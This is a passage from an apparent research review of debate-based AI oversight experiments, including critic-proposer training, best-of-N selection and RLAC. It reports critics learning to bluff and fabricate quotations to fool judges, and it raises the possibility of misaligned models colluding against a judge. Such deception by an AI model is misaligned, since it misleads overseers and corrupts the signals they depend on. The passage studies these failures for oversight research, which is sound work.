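The Google DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems, arguing that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given and judge most solutions, and that the other team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. When nearly all solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win mainly by bluffing.

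Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also had it in Google DeepMind's main experiment. The length limit probably matters at least as much, since Google DeepMind's critic took over when it had no limit. The judge's task may matter too. A complaint that a proof is incomplete is a reason to reject it if the judge is assessing its validity, but not if only the final answer counts.

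The judge's own reasoning also seems to matter. Google DeepMind's standard judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the critic began to fabricate, much like the Qwen critic. This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helps a judge only if the judge checks the critic's claims. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

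Prover–estimator debate, which was designed to handle obfuscated arguments, has also had a small trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models to play the two roles, using questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that the small scale doesn't explain the failure. That seems too strong, because such small models can barely follow passages of several thousand words, and the prover went through at most 20 rounds of updates.

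### Cheaper substitutes for training

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers also use *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes several answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. Choosing from more answers puts more pressure on the judge, much as further training does. The research group Arcadia Alignment used this method to study the proposer and the critic separately. For each of 28 tasks in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged them. At about $500 per question, this was still expensive, though cheaper than training.

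Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made programs less accurate but raised accuracy on puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic stopped the decline on programs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where the judge approved more proofs and fewer of them were correct. Allowing the proposer more reasoning did not explain the gains on programs and puzzles.

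However, selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing to the benefit of an ordinary critique. This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that the critic has to learn along with the proposer, but both results could be right. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of a model's answers. About 10% of the time, a set of ten answers to a question will include the trick, and it will then be selected. But selection starts afresh with every question, while training can reinforce a trick that worked on one question until it appears in almost every answer. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough when answers are only selected, but not when the model is trained. The small sample could also have hidden a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

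A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's verdicts over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique helped very little in most settings. Some of the apparent benefit of opposition may therefore come from giving the judge several chances to assess the same solution.

A 2026 reworking of the experiment with handwritten digits suggests the same thing. Researchers divided small pictures into 36 squares and let the judge, a simple image classifier, see only four. A lone speaker named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In a debate, a critic chose two of the four to make the judge doubt the speaker's answer. A computer worked out the speakers' best moves, so they did no learning, and the researchers could make them play at any level from random to perfect.

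As a lone speaker played better, its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures, because it found rare combinations of squares that misled the judge. In debates, the critic prevented this and accuracy hardly changed, so with perfect play debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than the lone speaker. The researchers also tried averaging the judge's opinions over all 58,905 ways of choosing four squares, with no speaker selecting the evidence. Debate never beat this simpler method by more than 2.9 points, so the critic added little information.

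When the researchers trained the judge on the kind of selections it would face, debate no longer did better than a lone speaker. On handwritten digits, the lone speaker's answers were right 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best form of debate. A judge that has learned how the speakers choose their evidence may not need a critic when the evidence comes from pictures. This may not hold for text, because four random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it, whereas four random squares often reveal something about a picture. The speakers also gave no arguments, so the experiment doesn't test whether a critic's reasoning can help a judge that would otherwise miss an error.

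### Whether the critic has to be honest

The Google DeepMind researchers don't think it matters if the critic lies, as long as the proposer ends up giving correct answers. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, because its job is to challenge every solution as strongly as it can.

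The experiments give this view some support. Proposals improved in the Qwen experiment while the critiques became empty. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead the judge made the verdicts worse, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy.

This works only up to a point, because the judge still has to favour correct solutions over wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, the proposer gets the same reward for both, and a developer without the correct answers to check against may not notice. The critic's honesty therefore matters for training the proposer too, even if a moderate amount of bluffing does little harm.

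A further objection follows from one of the researchers' own reasons for using debate, their worry that a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in its supervision may become less trustworthy in general. The same model plays both roles with the same parameters, so whenever the critic wins with a fabricated quotation, training rewards fabrication in the model that people will later use. Training a separate model as the critic would avoid this but require twice the memory. The experiment measured accuracy in mathematics and not honesty in other tasks, so it can't show whether fabrication spreads to them.

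A correct final answer does not guarantee a trustworthy explanation. The judge in this experiment ruled only on the final answer, so a proposer could earn full reward for reaching a right answer through faulty reasoning. The critiques are even less reliable. In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a walk starting at the middle of three points in a row, the program gave 6. A critique said the correct figure was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being right. The program was wrong, but the correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other end. The critique gave the right training signal, but it would have misled anyone who read it to learn the answer.

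A developer who also wants to use debates to catch bad answers while the model is in use needs more from the critic. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that a debate is informative only if both sides are trying to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They suggest using debates as a check only after training models through debate.

One possible remedy is to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but this requires true answers and is hard to learn from. The researchers' critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely. The Qwen team suggests penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an attack was baseless, and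 having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

*RLAC* (2025) bases the critic's reward on an outside check instead of the judge's opinion. The critic names one specific fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the check determines whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0. If not, the critic gets 0 and the writer gets 1, so the critic gains nothing by being persuasive. After this training, 88.9% of the facts stated in a Qwen model's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% after a method that checked every fact. RLAC also needed less than a fifth as many checks. A critic that learned during training worked better than a fixed one.

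This resembles the dispute over invoices, in which the critic must point to one entry that the judge can look up. It requires something outside the debate that can settle a single claim, such as an encyclopedia or a test run of the program. If the claim is that a research plan overlooks a promising alternative, the outside check would have to be another judge, and the critic could learn to exploit that judge too.
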